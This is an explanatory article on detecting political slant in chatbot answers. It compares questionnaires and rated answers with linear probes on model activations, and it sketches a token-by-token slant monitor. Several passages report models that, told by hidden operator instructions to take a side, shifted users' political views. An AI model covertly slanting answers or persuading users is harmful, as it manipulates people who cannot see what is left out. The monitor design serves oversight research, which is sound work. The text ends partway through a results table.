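# Monitoring the Political Slant of Language Model Answers with Internal Probes

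## Political slant in a model's answers and three ways to look for it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. Their answers to political questions sometimes favour one side. Researchers have looked for this slant mostly with questionnaires written for human voters, and increasingly by rating the answers themselves. A newer method looks for slant in the model's internal activity while it generates an answer, using a simple classifier called a probe.

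*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) prints an essay on US immigration by a small open model, Mistral-7b-instruct. The first half gives the supporters' case that immigrants fill labour shortages in healthcare and technology, bring new ideas, pay taxes and start businesses. The second half gives the opponents' worries about jobs and integration. If the essay had stopped halfway, it would have had the kind of slant that monitoring looks for, because readers would have seen only one side. It would still have stated no opinion of its own, since it attributes every claim to others, and each claim might be true.

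Real answers do this more subtly. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked ChatGPT whom to vote for in the 2026 Senate race. With memory of earlier conversations switched off, the answer endorsed nobody, but two AI judges still rated it −1.5 on a scale from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

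### What counts as slant

Political slant is the degree to which an answer favours one political side in its content, emphasis or wording. One-sided framing means presenting a contested question mainly through one side's arguments, sources or vocabulary, whether or not the answer states an opinion.

Stating a political opinion is a separate fault from covering the sides unevenly. Mistral's essay on abortion, in the same paper, presents both sides and then calls the right to choose "a fundamental human right" without attributing that view to either side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores the two faults separately, as "personal political expression" and "asymmetric coverage". Factual error is also different from slant. OpenAI points out that selective evidence can slant an answer even when every fact in it is correct, and a chatbot can get a polling date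 wrong without favouring anyone.

Refusals are harder to place politically because a slant can appear in the pattern of refusals even though a single refusal has no political content. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, asked 18 models about the good and bad effects of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies. The models declined 35.6% of the questions about harm from Biden's policies and 16.9% of those about harm from Trump's. A monitor that scores answers one at a time would miss this difference.

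Users sometimes ask for slant. Someone who wants a speech against gun control should get one, and OpenAI's definition of asymmetric coverage exempts such requests. A harder case is a user who doesn't ask for a slanted answer but words the question in one side's language. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models matched questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for models with public weights (the numbers set during training) and in 4.2% for closed models. The answers in these pairs are slanted even though nobody requested it, so an auditor who records answers without the exact prompts cannot tell where the slant came from.

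### Neutral by whose standard

Calling an answer slanted implies that some other answer would be unslanted, and people disagree about which one. They may want equal space for both sides, an answer that follows the evidence, or one that both sides can accept.

On climate change, giving each side equal space and following the evidence can produce different answers. A chatbot that gives equal space would spend half its answer on the doubters' view when asked whether climate change is occurring. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, warn of "both-sidesism", where a less credible view appears as valid as a well-supported one. An answer that follows the evidence would give the doubters a sentence at most, and some readers would reject it as partisan. Evidence alone cannot settle whether to tax carbon, because the answer also depends on how people weigh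 costs and duties.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, use this same pair of questions to mark the limits of their definition, which covers only disputes about values. They first set aside any answer if another answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Among the rest, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. They tested the idea on 20 US issues with 7,434 participants. An answer with one short paragraph for each side was most often the best, and the two sides' approval of such answers differed by less than 5% on average. On value questions, then, giving each side equal space can be fairly compatible with being acceptable to both. These aims can still conflict with the evidence, and many political questions mix facts and values in one sentence.

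Fisher and colleagues argue that no neutral point exists, because a moderate view is itself a political position and silence tends to help whoever is already stronger. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recalls the philosopher John Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect cannot all hold at once, and that neutrality of effect cannot be achieved. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, respond by dropping the word "bias" and reporting where models fall on the same scales as US legislators, judges and voters. A slant monitor could do the same, reporting how far an answer leans relative to a named reference group and leaving people to decide how much lean is too much.

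### Why slant is a safety matter

A single model answers a very large number of people, who cannot see what its answers leave out. Potter and colleagues ask what companies should do about models that shift political views through routine use that breaks no rule. Aldahoul and colleagues worry instead that a company or government could use its model to push a view. How serious these concerns are depends on whether slanted answers change people's minds, and experiments on this have produced conflicting results.

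Potter and colleagues recruited 935 registered US voters while Biden was still running in 2024. In the study, 695 of them had a five-exchange conversation about the two candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. The other 240, the control group, wrote down their own thoughts. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three models' answers favoured Biden. Among the people who talked to a model, the average leaning toward Biden rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and his margin in the sample widened from 0.7% to 4.6%. Relative to the control group, the gain was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model.

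It is less clear that the models' slant caused the shifts. GPT-4, the least pro-Biden of the three models, produced the largest gain over the control group. But among undecided voters, more strongly pro-Biden replies went with larger shifts. Potter and colleagues leave open which feature of the conversations changed people's views.

Aldahoul and colleagues tested the question more directly. Their 1,523 participants considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, most after a three-minute chat with a model. For each topic, the team chose models whose measured positions lay toward one end or the other. It told some models to argue for that side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The instruction to argue moved participants an additional 10.6 percentage points toward the model's side. Without it, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, and the confidence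 interval excluded the smallest effect the team had preregistered as meaningful.

Other studies also found that instructed models persuade people. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with hidden liberal, conservative or neutral instructions and asked them to divide a city budget. Republicans who consulted the liberal version moved 5.0 points of the budget into education and took 6.6 points out of public safety. Participants who noticed the bias were no less affected by it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the finding from attitudes to behaviour, reporting sizeable effects from models instructed to win signatures for real UK petitions.

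The evidence that slanted answers cause harm is strong when someone has told the model to take a side, but weak for the milder slant of ordinary answers. The first case is still a reason to want a monitor, because an operator can put such an instruction where users never see it. If noticing the bias gives users little protection, a warning label on the answer may not give much either.

### Questionnaires, ratings and probes

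| Instrument | What it observes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questionnaire | Which option a model picks from a set list | Any way of sending the model prompts |
| Rating of finished text | The wording of a complete answer | The answers themselves |
| Probe | Numbers the model computes while it writes | The model's weights, or its developer's help |

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible replies from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The replies determine a position on an economic axis and a social one.

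Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had forced models to pick an option. Without that requirement, all ten models they tested often declined to choose, and four never gave a valid answer. In 63 of the 100 invalid replies they read, the model argued both sides. Forcing a choice would have turned those replies into positions, creating the appearance of a slant that the free text did not show.

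The same 100 replies show how a questionnaire can miss slant. In 95 of them the model said it could not hold an opinion, and in 22 it argued for one side only. At least 17 replies must therefore have combined a disclaimer with a one-sided argument, and a questionnaire has no answer option for that combination.

Small changes in wording also changed the results. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" a proposition, instead of for its "perspective", shifted its place on the compass by more than the distance between Biden and Trump. When the team asked for free text, such as a blog post, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 23. On economic questions, about two thirds of the changes were from left to right, so the multiple-choice format had exaggerated the leftward lean of these two models. But the free-text prompts still required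 a clear stance, which most users don't ask for, and their results also varied with wording.

Those models are old now, but newer ones have the same problem. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that language, instruction wording and option order all significantly moved the compass positions of the seven Gemma and Qwen models it tested above one billion parameters. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the compass because it allows consistent comparison across millions of responses, where free text would cost too much to generate. Aldahoul and colleagues, however, found that answers stayed fairly stable when they reworded a voter survey. Agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

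A model's survey answers can be stable and still poorly predict the slant of its replies in conversation. OpenAI's GPT models were among the most liberal in Aldahoul and colleagues' structured tests. But when AI judges compared replies to 883 real political questions, they labelled 80.8% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 neutral, and these replies had the smallest net liberal lean of the six sources compared. The two tests covered different GPT versions, so the contrast is only rough.

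Rating finished text avoids the artificial format. The rater can be a person or a text judge, which is a language model instructed to rate the slant of an answer. OpenAI uses a GPT-5 model to grade replies to about 500 prompts this way. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) ask for a model's stance on politicians' posts through five multiple-choice prompts and two free replies, and discard cases where the methods conflict.

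The result then depends on the rater and on what the rater has to judge. Potter and colleagues did not use GPT-4 as a judge because it often mixed up which candidate a text favoured. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) sorted free-text answers on 107 Swedish political issues by whether they supported the proposition in the prompt. GPT's answers were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues, while Grok's were mostly supportive on 50. Some propositions come from the left and others from the right, so a count of supportive answers does not measure left–right slant.

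A probe examines the computation that produces the words. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. It turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's list and adds the result to that list. The list, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called the residual stream.

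Attention heads, small units that move information between tokens, produce part of what a layer adds. For example, a head can bring information from "immigrants" to the word "they" a line later. The rest comes from a small network that processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model compares the final list, r, with a stored list, u, for every token in its vocabulary. A token's probability is proportional to exp(u · r), so a closer match makes the token more likely. The model draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and starts again.

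Activations are the numbers at any point in this process. Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the models Kim and colleagues studied, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every token has 1,024 head outputs besides the residual stream. A linear probe takes one such output, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Researchers fit the weights on examples whose politics they already know, such as prompts that name US lawmakers with known voting records. A negative score then means the probe places the example on the left, and a positive score means it places it on the right.

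The sum takes almost no computing and can be calculated at every token, before the answer is complete. Kim and colleagues used a single head to shade the immigration essay word by word from blue to red. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, but only the developer can do it with ChatGPT or Claude. Researchers have studied such probes closely on small open models, but using one to flag slanted answers in a working chatbot, with known error rates, is still mostly a proposal. Readers see only the words, so if a probe's score disagrees with careful ratings of the text, the probe may be measuring something other than slant.

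## Probing studies: can political viewpoint be read from activations?

Researchers have built probes that use a model's activations to predict a lawmaker's voting record, a news outlet's slant or the party of a tweet's author. The probes predict well on examples set aside for testing. It is harder to tell what information they use, because a famous name or a writer's habits can reveal a party without any political argument.

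### Fitting a probe

To fit a probe, researchers give the model labelled examples one at a time, record the activations at a chosen point, and look for weights that turn those numbers into the labels. Suppose the label is a score from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). For example i, let xᵢ be the list of activations, yᵢ the true score and θ the list of weights. The probe's prediction is the weighted sum θ · xᵢ. Kim and colleagues used ridge regression, which picks the θ that makes this total as small as possible:

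Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

The first part adds up the squared errors. The second part is a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. Without the penalty, a probe with many weights and few examples can fit chance patterns in those examples and then predict poorly on new ones.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Imagine a model whose activation is only two numbers long, and four lawmakers:

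| Lawmaker | Activation | True score | Prediction (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 1) | −0.7 | −0.73 |
| B | (−1, −2) | −0.5 | −0.36 |
| C | (1, 2) | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0.9 | 0.73 |

The first number rises with conservatism, while the second is unrelated to it and might track how often a lawmaker is in the news. With λ = 1, the best weights are 0.36 for the first number and 0 for the second. The first weight would be 0.4 with no penalty and 0.2 with λ = 10. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, here the horizontal axis, and the probe score measures how far along that direction an example lies.

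A good fit on A to D is weak evidence that the probe works, since the weights were chosen to fit them, so the probe needs to be tested on new lawmakers. Suppose three new lawmakers have activations (−1.5, 2), (0.5, 1) and (1.5, −2), for which the probe predicts scores of −0.55, 0.18 and 0.55. If their true scores are −0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the probe ranks the liberal correctly but swaps the two conservatives. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings on a scale from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and here it is 0.5. To use all their data for testing, researchers usually use cross-validation, in which they split the examples into parts, hold out each part in turn for testing while fitting the probe on the rest, and average the results.

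### Lawmakers and news outlets

Kim and colleagues wrote prompts for 552 politicians, comprising everyone who served in the House or Senate of the 116th Congress (2019–2021), plus the president. The prompt for Elizabeth Warren, for example, asked for a statement by "Elizabeth Warren, a politician in the United States" and began the answer with "In 2019, Elizabeth Warren said that". The team recorded the activations right after those opening words, before the model had written anything.

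The label for each politician was a DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists compute from voting records so that lawmakers who vote together get similar scores. It runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The team fitted a separate probe to each of the 1,024 attention heads using a random half of the lawmakers, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The best single head reached a rank correlation of 0.854 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.846 in Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.861 in Vicuna-7b, a version of Llama-2 with extra training for conversation. Many heads in layers 10 to 20 came close to 0.8. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the correlations to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885. The penalty helped a little, as the best Llama-2 head reached 0.818 without it.

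A weighted sum might miss more complicated patterns in the activations, so the team also tried small neural networks as probes. These did about as well, scoring 0.855 for Llama-2, 0.838 for Mistral and 0.872 for Vicuna.

Another worry is that the activations of 1,024 heads contain so many numbers that some probe could fit any label. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the best correlation fell to about 0.15, roughly the highest expected by chance among 1,024 probes. They also replaced each score y with sin(10y), which scrambles the order of the scale because it rises and falls about three times between −1 and 1. The best probes then reached only about 0.55. When they cubed the scores, which keeps their order but squeezes moderates together near zero, the rank correlation barely changed, but the share of variance that the probes explained fell from about 0.83 to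 about 0.61. The activations therefore match the original scale better than the cubed one.

Kim and colleagues also tested their lawmaker probes on 400 US news outlets with slant scores from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts rate articles together. Each prompt began a news report with the outlet's name and "reported that". They averaged the predictions from the 32 attention heads that had worked best for lawmakers, and the resulting rankings correlated with the Ad Fontes rankings at 0.798 in Llama-2, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna. The probes had not been refitted to the Ad Fontes scores, so they must have captured something broader than memorised voting records.

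### Party labels and famous names

The broader signal that the probes detect could still be fairly crude. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) points out that DW-NOMINATE scores follow party very closely. Suppose a Congress has two parties of equal size whose scores do not overlap, which is nearly true of the 116th. A predictor that gave every Democrat one score and every Republican another would have a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true scores, which matches the best probes.

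The probes seem to capture more than the party label. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would reach an overall rank correlation of only 0.75. To reach the reported 0.85 to 0.89, it would also need a rank correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5 within each party. So the probes probably separate the parties very well but rank lawmakers within them only moderately well. Kim and colleagues do not report the within-party correlations that would confirm or refute this. The distinction matters because a monitor has to tell a mild lean from a strong one, as well as left from right.

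Every prompt in these tests also contained a well-known name and little else. Nourji (2026) tested how much the name contributes in a Brown University thesis, *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*. One set of prompts copied the lawmaker template, and another asked the model to reverse the letters of the same lawmakers' names and output nothing else, a task with no political content. Nourji fitted new probes to the activations from each set, and to those from prompts about earlier Congresses and the European Parliament. The table gives the rank correlation of the best head in each case.

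| Prompts | Llama-2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th Congress, statement prompt | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| 106th Congress (1999–2001) | 0.828 | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| 107th Congress (2001–2003) | 0.830 | 0.866 | 0.798 |
| 108th Congress (2003–2005) | 0.839 | 0.870 | 0.809 |
| European Parliament (1999–2004) | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| 116th Congress, letter reversal | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

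Most of the signal remains when the task is only to reverse the letters of a politician's name. The models evidently retrieve something about a politician's reputation whenever the name appears, even if the task doesn't require it. The scores on the reversal task are also close to 0.75, which party affiliation alone could produce.

Asking for a political statement adds between 0.08 and 0.20, and it changes which heads best predict ideology. Nourji ranked all the heads by how well they predicted ideology. Rankings from different Congresses agreed at 0.95 to 0.99, but rankings from the political prompts and the reversal prompts agreed at only 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji concludes that the probes detect an ideology signal partly tied to politicians' identities, and that the evidence does not isolate an abstract representation of ideology.

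The news-outlet result has the same weakness, since Fox News and NBC also have political reputations. This could cause false alarms in a monitor. A neutral, factual answer about where a senator went to school could get a strongly partisan score because of the senator's name.

Zhang also applied the lawmaker probe to pictures, using Qwen3-VL, which converts an image into tokens and processes them in the same layers as text. Zhang fitted the probe on text prompts and averaged its scores over each image's tokens. These averages correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.54 across 550 official portraits of members of Congress. For 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter, including rallies, graphics and memes, the correlation was 0.58 after averaging by member.

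The portraits only partly solve the problem because, as Zhang acknowledges, the model may recognise the faces. The Twitter images are better evidence, though many of them probably also show the politicians. Zhang interprets the results to mean that identity, party, ideology and visual style share one direction inside the model. If so, a probe can transfer to very different material, but its score will combine who is in a text with which side the text favours.

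### Congressional tweets

Fitting the probe on political writing avoids some of this. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. Tam argues that a voting score places a legislator on a scale but does not describe how partisans talk, which is what a language model has to reproduce.

Tam ran each tweet through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and recorded the residual stream, a list of 4,096 numbers, at the last token in every layer. The label was the tweet author's party. Because there were only two possible labels, Tam used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum as before and converts it into a probability. Tam scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

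In the first few layers, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70. It then rose, passing 0.92 at layer 14 and reaching about 0.945 near the final layer. The paper's headline figure, 0.945 at layer 18, comes from projecting the tweets onto the fitted direction. The cross-validated AUC for that layer, 0.935, is a better estimate of performance on new tweets.

Tam also tried a simpler direction at layer 18, the line from the average Democratic activation to the average Republican one. Its AUC was only 0.715. Tam takes the lower score as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. Another possibility is that tweets also vary in topic, length and other ways, and this variation is large compared with the difference between the averages. Fitting a probe can adjust its weights to cancel much of that variation.

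When Tam asked the model directly which party each tweet came from, it answered correctly 64.4% of the time. This is an accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with an AUC. If the probe's scores are roughly bell-shaped for each party, a cut-off halfway between the two parties' average scores would classify a little over 80% of tweets correctly. The gap between probing and asking is therefore nearer to 20 points than 30.

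Tam attributes part of the gap between the probe and the model's own answers to tweets with no partisan signal, such as Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus". The model can only guess on those, whereas the probe can score them near the middle and lose little AUC. Such tweets can't explain the whole gap. If the model guessed on them and got all the others right, with equal numbers from each party, about 71% of the tweets would have to lack a signal, and no probe that used political content alone could get an AUC above about 0.75. Either the model fails to use information it holds when asked a direct question, or the probe relies on cues other than political content, or both.

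### Recognising the author

"Happy Festivus" could be such a cue. The phrase expresses no political position, but in this dataset it marks the writer as a Republican. A probe fitted on some of Paul's tweets could classify his other tweets by recognising his habits.

Whether this happened depends on how Tam divided the data. The paper describes five-fold cross-validation but does not say that all of a member's tweets stayed in the same fold. The average member contributed hundreds of tweets, so a random split would put nearly every author in both the training and the test data. The 0.935 would then measure performance on new tweets by authors already in the training data. Performance on new authors could be lower, and Tam does not report it. That is the relevant measure for a monitor, because a chatbot is always a new author. The dataset includes each tweet's account name, so holding out whole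 authors would be a simple way to test this. Kim and colleagues didn't have this problem because they used one prompt per lawmaker, so no lawmaker appeared in both the training and the test data.

Control tasks are an established way to measure how much a probe gains from memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an older language model called ELMo. For comparison, they created a control task in which each word in the vocabulary got a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label.

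A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it could have got most of its score on the real task by memorising. This is an argument for linear probes, though the 71.2% on the control task shows that they memorise too.

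Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0).

The shuffled scores in the lawmaker study look similar, but they test whether the procedure finds patterns in noise, not whether a probe relies on names. Memorising words can help a probe because they recur between training and test data, whereas each lawmaker appears only once, so memorising a shuffled score cannot help with the lawmakers in the other half.

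A proper control for the tweets would be to assign each member of Congress a party at random, label all of that member's tweets with it, and train a new probe. An AUC near 0.5 on held-out tweets from the same members would mean that the probe can't recognise authors, while an AUC near 0.9 would mean that author recognition could account for most of the published result. Tam reports no such control.

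*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation copied from one point in a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a task. Activations from early points help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives every activation from the same position the same random label. A second shuffles the true labels among activations from the same position, so that a probe can gain only from differences between positions. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B. A similar control for political probes could shuffle party labels among tweets on the same topic, to show how much a probe gains from one party tweeting more about the border and the other more about abortion.

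*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that the original control task is unlike real language because it gives each word one fixed random label. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task. This objection is weaker for an author control, since a politician's party almost always stays the same from one tweet to the next.

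A bigger limitation is that high selectivity rules out memorising but not reliance on a feature that merely correlates with party. If the parties also differ in style, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far in saying that high selectivity shows the model genuinely encodes the target property. In a second paper on the same probe, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam finds that the probe scores formal, numbered text as Republican, apparently because Republicans wrote more of it in the tweet data. A probe could make this mistake and still easily pass an author control.

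### Separate economic and social axes

A single left–right score also hides disagreements within each side. France's National Front, which most people place on the far right, has supported economic policies usually associated with the left. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue for four separate scales: economic (equality or markets), diplomatic (global or national), civil (liberty or authority) and social (progress or tradition).

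The researchers collected 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each, following a definition of the relevant scale. They then fitted probes for each scale in eight models with one to eight billion parameters each. On held-out statements, the best linear probes averaged 92% to 96% accuracy, depending on the model.

Hu and colleagues found that some directions that should differ were very similar in an early layer. At layer 8 of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing idea, had a similarity of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one, where 1 would mean the two were identical. By layer 28 the similarity had fallen to −0.17. The researchers used a method other than linear probing, but the same problem could affect a left–right probe fitted in an early layer.

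A single left–right probe did well on held-out statements by GPT-4o but worse on statements based on a political quiz and a media-bias website, where probes for the four separate scales stayed accurate. The quiz results are weaker evidence because the team had also used the quiz to define the four scales. GPT-4o wrote all the training statements on request, so the probes may partly detect how it imitates each side.

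This study also helps explain why Tam's simpler direction performed poorly. Hu and colleagues also tried the difference between averages, which reached 92% accuracy in the same Llama 3 model, compared with 96% for fitted probes. Their statements came in pairs on the same headline, so subtracting one average from the other largely cancels out topic. Tweets have no such pairing. Anyone building a slant probe would probably benefit from collecting pairs of texts that differ in politics and in as little else as possible.

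### Other countries and languages

The left–right scale learned from American lawmakers fits some countries much better than others. Kim and colleagues applied their lawmaker probes, without refitting, to prompts naming 411 political parties around the world. They compared the results with scores from the Manifesto Project, which rates parties by their election programmes. The overall rank correlation was 0.531. It was high in New Zealand (0.920), Australia (0.916), Canada (0.883) and the United Kingdom (0.845), but weak elsewhere and negative in some countries. Where it is negative, a monitor built on American data would tend to label left-wing parties as right-wing and vice versa.

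Refitting the probes on local data helps only partly. Nourji fitted new probes for 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999–2004, using scores computed from their votes by the same method as DW-NOMINATE. The best heads reached 0.415 to 0.667, well below the American figures. The age of the data does not explain the gap, since American Congresses from the same years gave results close to those for the 116th. Nourji suggests that English-language training text contains less about most European members, and that the left–right division in the Parliament may not match the American one. The first explanation fits the letter-reversal result, because if the probes depend on reputations, they should do worse for politicians with little reputation in the training data.

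The heads that were most useful for the 116th Congress also tended to be the most useful for the European Parliament. The two sets of head rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, much more strongly than either correlated with those for letter reversal. This is the best evidence in the thesis that the two legislatures share a political signal.

There is less evidence on languages other than English. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative statements, all in English. The probe on the best head classified 90% of statements correctly. They then used directions from the English statements to steer the model's answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, with some success. But they did not test whether the probes could classify text in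 those languages, so the probes' error rates outside English are unknown.

### Information the model holds and information it uses

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it to choose its words. For example, while Llama-2 was spelling a lawmaker's name backwards, its activations predicted the lawmaker's ideology with a score of 0.771, although ideology has no bearing on that task.

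*Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) adds a step that addresses this. It fits a probe for each political party and uses the probes to find stored vectors, inside the small networks in each layer, that point in a party's direction. It keeps a vector only if removing it makes the model less likely to produce that party's name on held-out prompts. This links the vectors to naming a party, but doesn't show that they affect the slant of an essay. Steering experiments test the link to longer text by adding a probe's direction to the activations while the model writes.

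A monitor could work without a causal link, as long as its scores reliably matched the slant of the finished text. That match could fail in ordinary use. A model that summarises a partisan article has to represent the article's politics to describe it, so a probe might give a high score to a fair summary. None of the tests on names, tweets or single statements would reveal this error, because their labels describe the input rather than the model's answer.

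Another limitation is that researchers fitted most of these political probes to models with at most about eight billion parameters. The most heavily studied models, Llama-2 and Llama 3.1, date from 2023 and 2024. Hu and colleagues saw a clearer separation between left and right in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model than in a three-billion one, which suggests that size may help. But the chatbots most people use are far larger and have had more training in how to handle political questions, and only their developers could run the same tests on them.

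## Scoring an answer token by token as the model writes

The probes in the previous section scored names, tweets and statements that researchers supplied. A monitor has to score the model's own words as they appear, then combine several hundred scores into a judgement on one answer. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the first step on a few essays. The best guides to the second step are two papers on probes built for other purposes, because both deal with engineering problems that a slant monitor would also face. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that checks Claude's conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks prompts to Gemini for cyberattacks.

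### The procedure

A slant monitor could work like this:

1. Choose where in the model to take the readings, such as the K attention heads that best predict held-out lawmakers, or the residual stream at one layer.
2. After each new token, take the weighted sum of the activations at that place. With several heads, average their sums.
3. Subtract the offset and smooth the scores, so that one odd token cannot set off an alarm.
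4. Combine the smoothed scores into one or more numbers for the whole answer.
5. Compare those numbers with a threshold for the left and another for the right.
6. Log the result, flag the answer, or send it to a person or a text judge for review.

Let xₕ,ₜ be the output of head h after t tokens, θₕ the probe's weights for that head and b the offset. The corrected score is then

sₜ = (1/K) Σₕ θₕ · xₕ,ₜ − b

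and a moving average mₜ smooths it:

mₜ = a·sₜ + (1 − a)·mₜ₋₁

A small value of a gives more weight to earlier tokens, which makes the line smoother. Cunningham and colleagues average over a sliding window of 16 tokens when they train their probe. When they use the probe, they switch to a moving average like the one above, which requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores. If one token scores −1.6 and the other 15 in the window score 0, the 16-token average is only −0.1, whereas a clause of 16 tokens that each score −0.4 averages −0.4.

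Scoring adds very little computation. Each head output in Llama-2-7b-chat is 128 numbers long, so reading 32 heads takes about 8,000 multiplications and additions per token, compared with roughly 14 billion for the model itself.

Tam chose layer 18 for steering partly because a change made there can still affect the later layers. A monitor changes nothing, so it could use the last layer or all of them. Cunningham and colleagues' weapons probe worked best when it used every layer, and its performance fell as they removed layers. Nobody has published the same comparison for political slant in a model's own answers.

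One weakness of this procedure is that the political probes were trained at a single point in each text, the end of a prompt or a tweet. A monitor would apply the same weights in the middle of sentences, in lists and in headings, where the probes were not trained.

### The immigration and abortion essays

Kim and colleagues scored every token of Mistral's essays to test whether their probes had only memorised lawmakers' scores. If they had, the probes' output should make no sense on an essay that names no lawmaker. The scoring used one head in layer 16, among the best predictors of lawmakers' ideology, with liberal scores shaded blue and conservative ones red.

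In the immigration essay, the words about the benefits that supporters see were colored blue, and those about immigration causing problems were colored red. The abortion essay has six sentences and is less regularly structured. The first sentence reports the view of pro-choice advocates, and the probe scored "a woman has the right to make decisions about her own body" as liberal. The second reports the pro-life view, and the score moved to the conservative side at "abortion is the intentional termination of a human life". The next three sentences cover the Supreme Court and state laws. The last sentence endorses the right to choose without attributing that view to anyone.

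Kim and colleagues discuss the shading of the two opening passages but not of the ending, the part that matters most for a monitor. The probe gave a liberal score to a claim in the opening that the essay only reported, so a liberal score on the last sentence would not show that the model had moved from reporting a view to endorsing it.

Kim and colleagues present two more essays in slides for a talk on the paper. The gun control essay lists proposed measures, gives the supporters' case, and ends with the opponents' argument that the Second Amendment protects gun ownership for hunting and self-defence. The climate change essay devotes about 100 words to people who consider it an urgent problem and about 60 to people who doubt that humans cause it.

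Kim and colleagues call these results qualitative and leave a systematic evaluation to future work. They do report summary figures for a larger set. Each of their three models wrote 90 essays, ten on each of nine divisive topics, from prompts that did not ask for either side. The team took readings from the 96 most predictive heads:

| Model | Average reading | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.054 | 0.349 |
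| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.143 | 0.649 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.048 | 0.356 |

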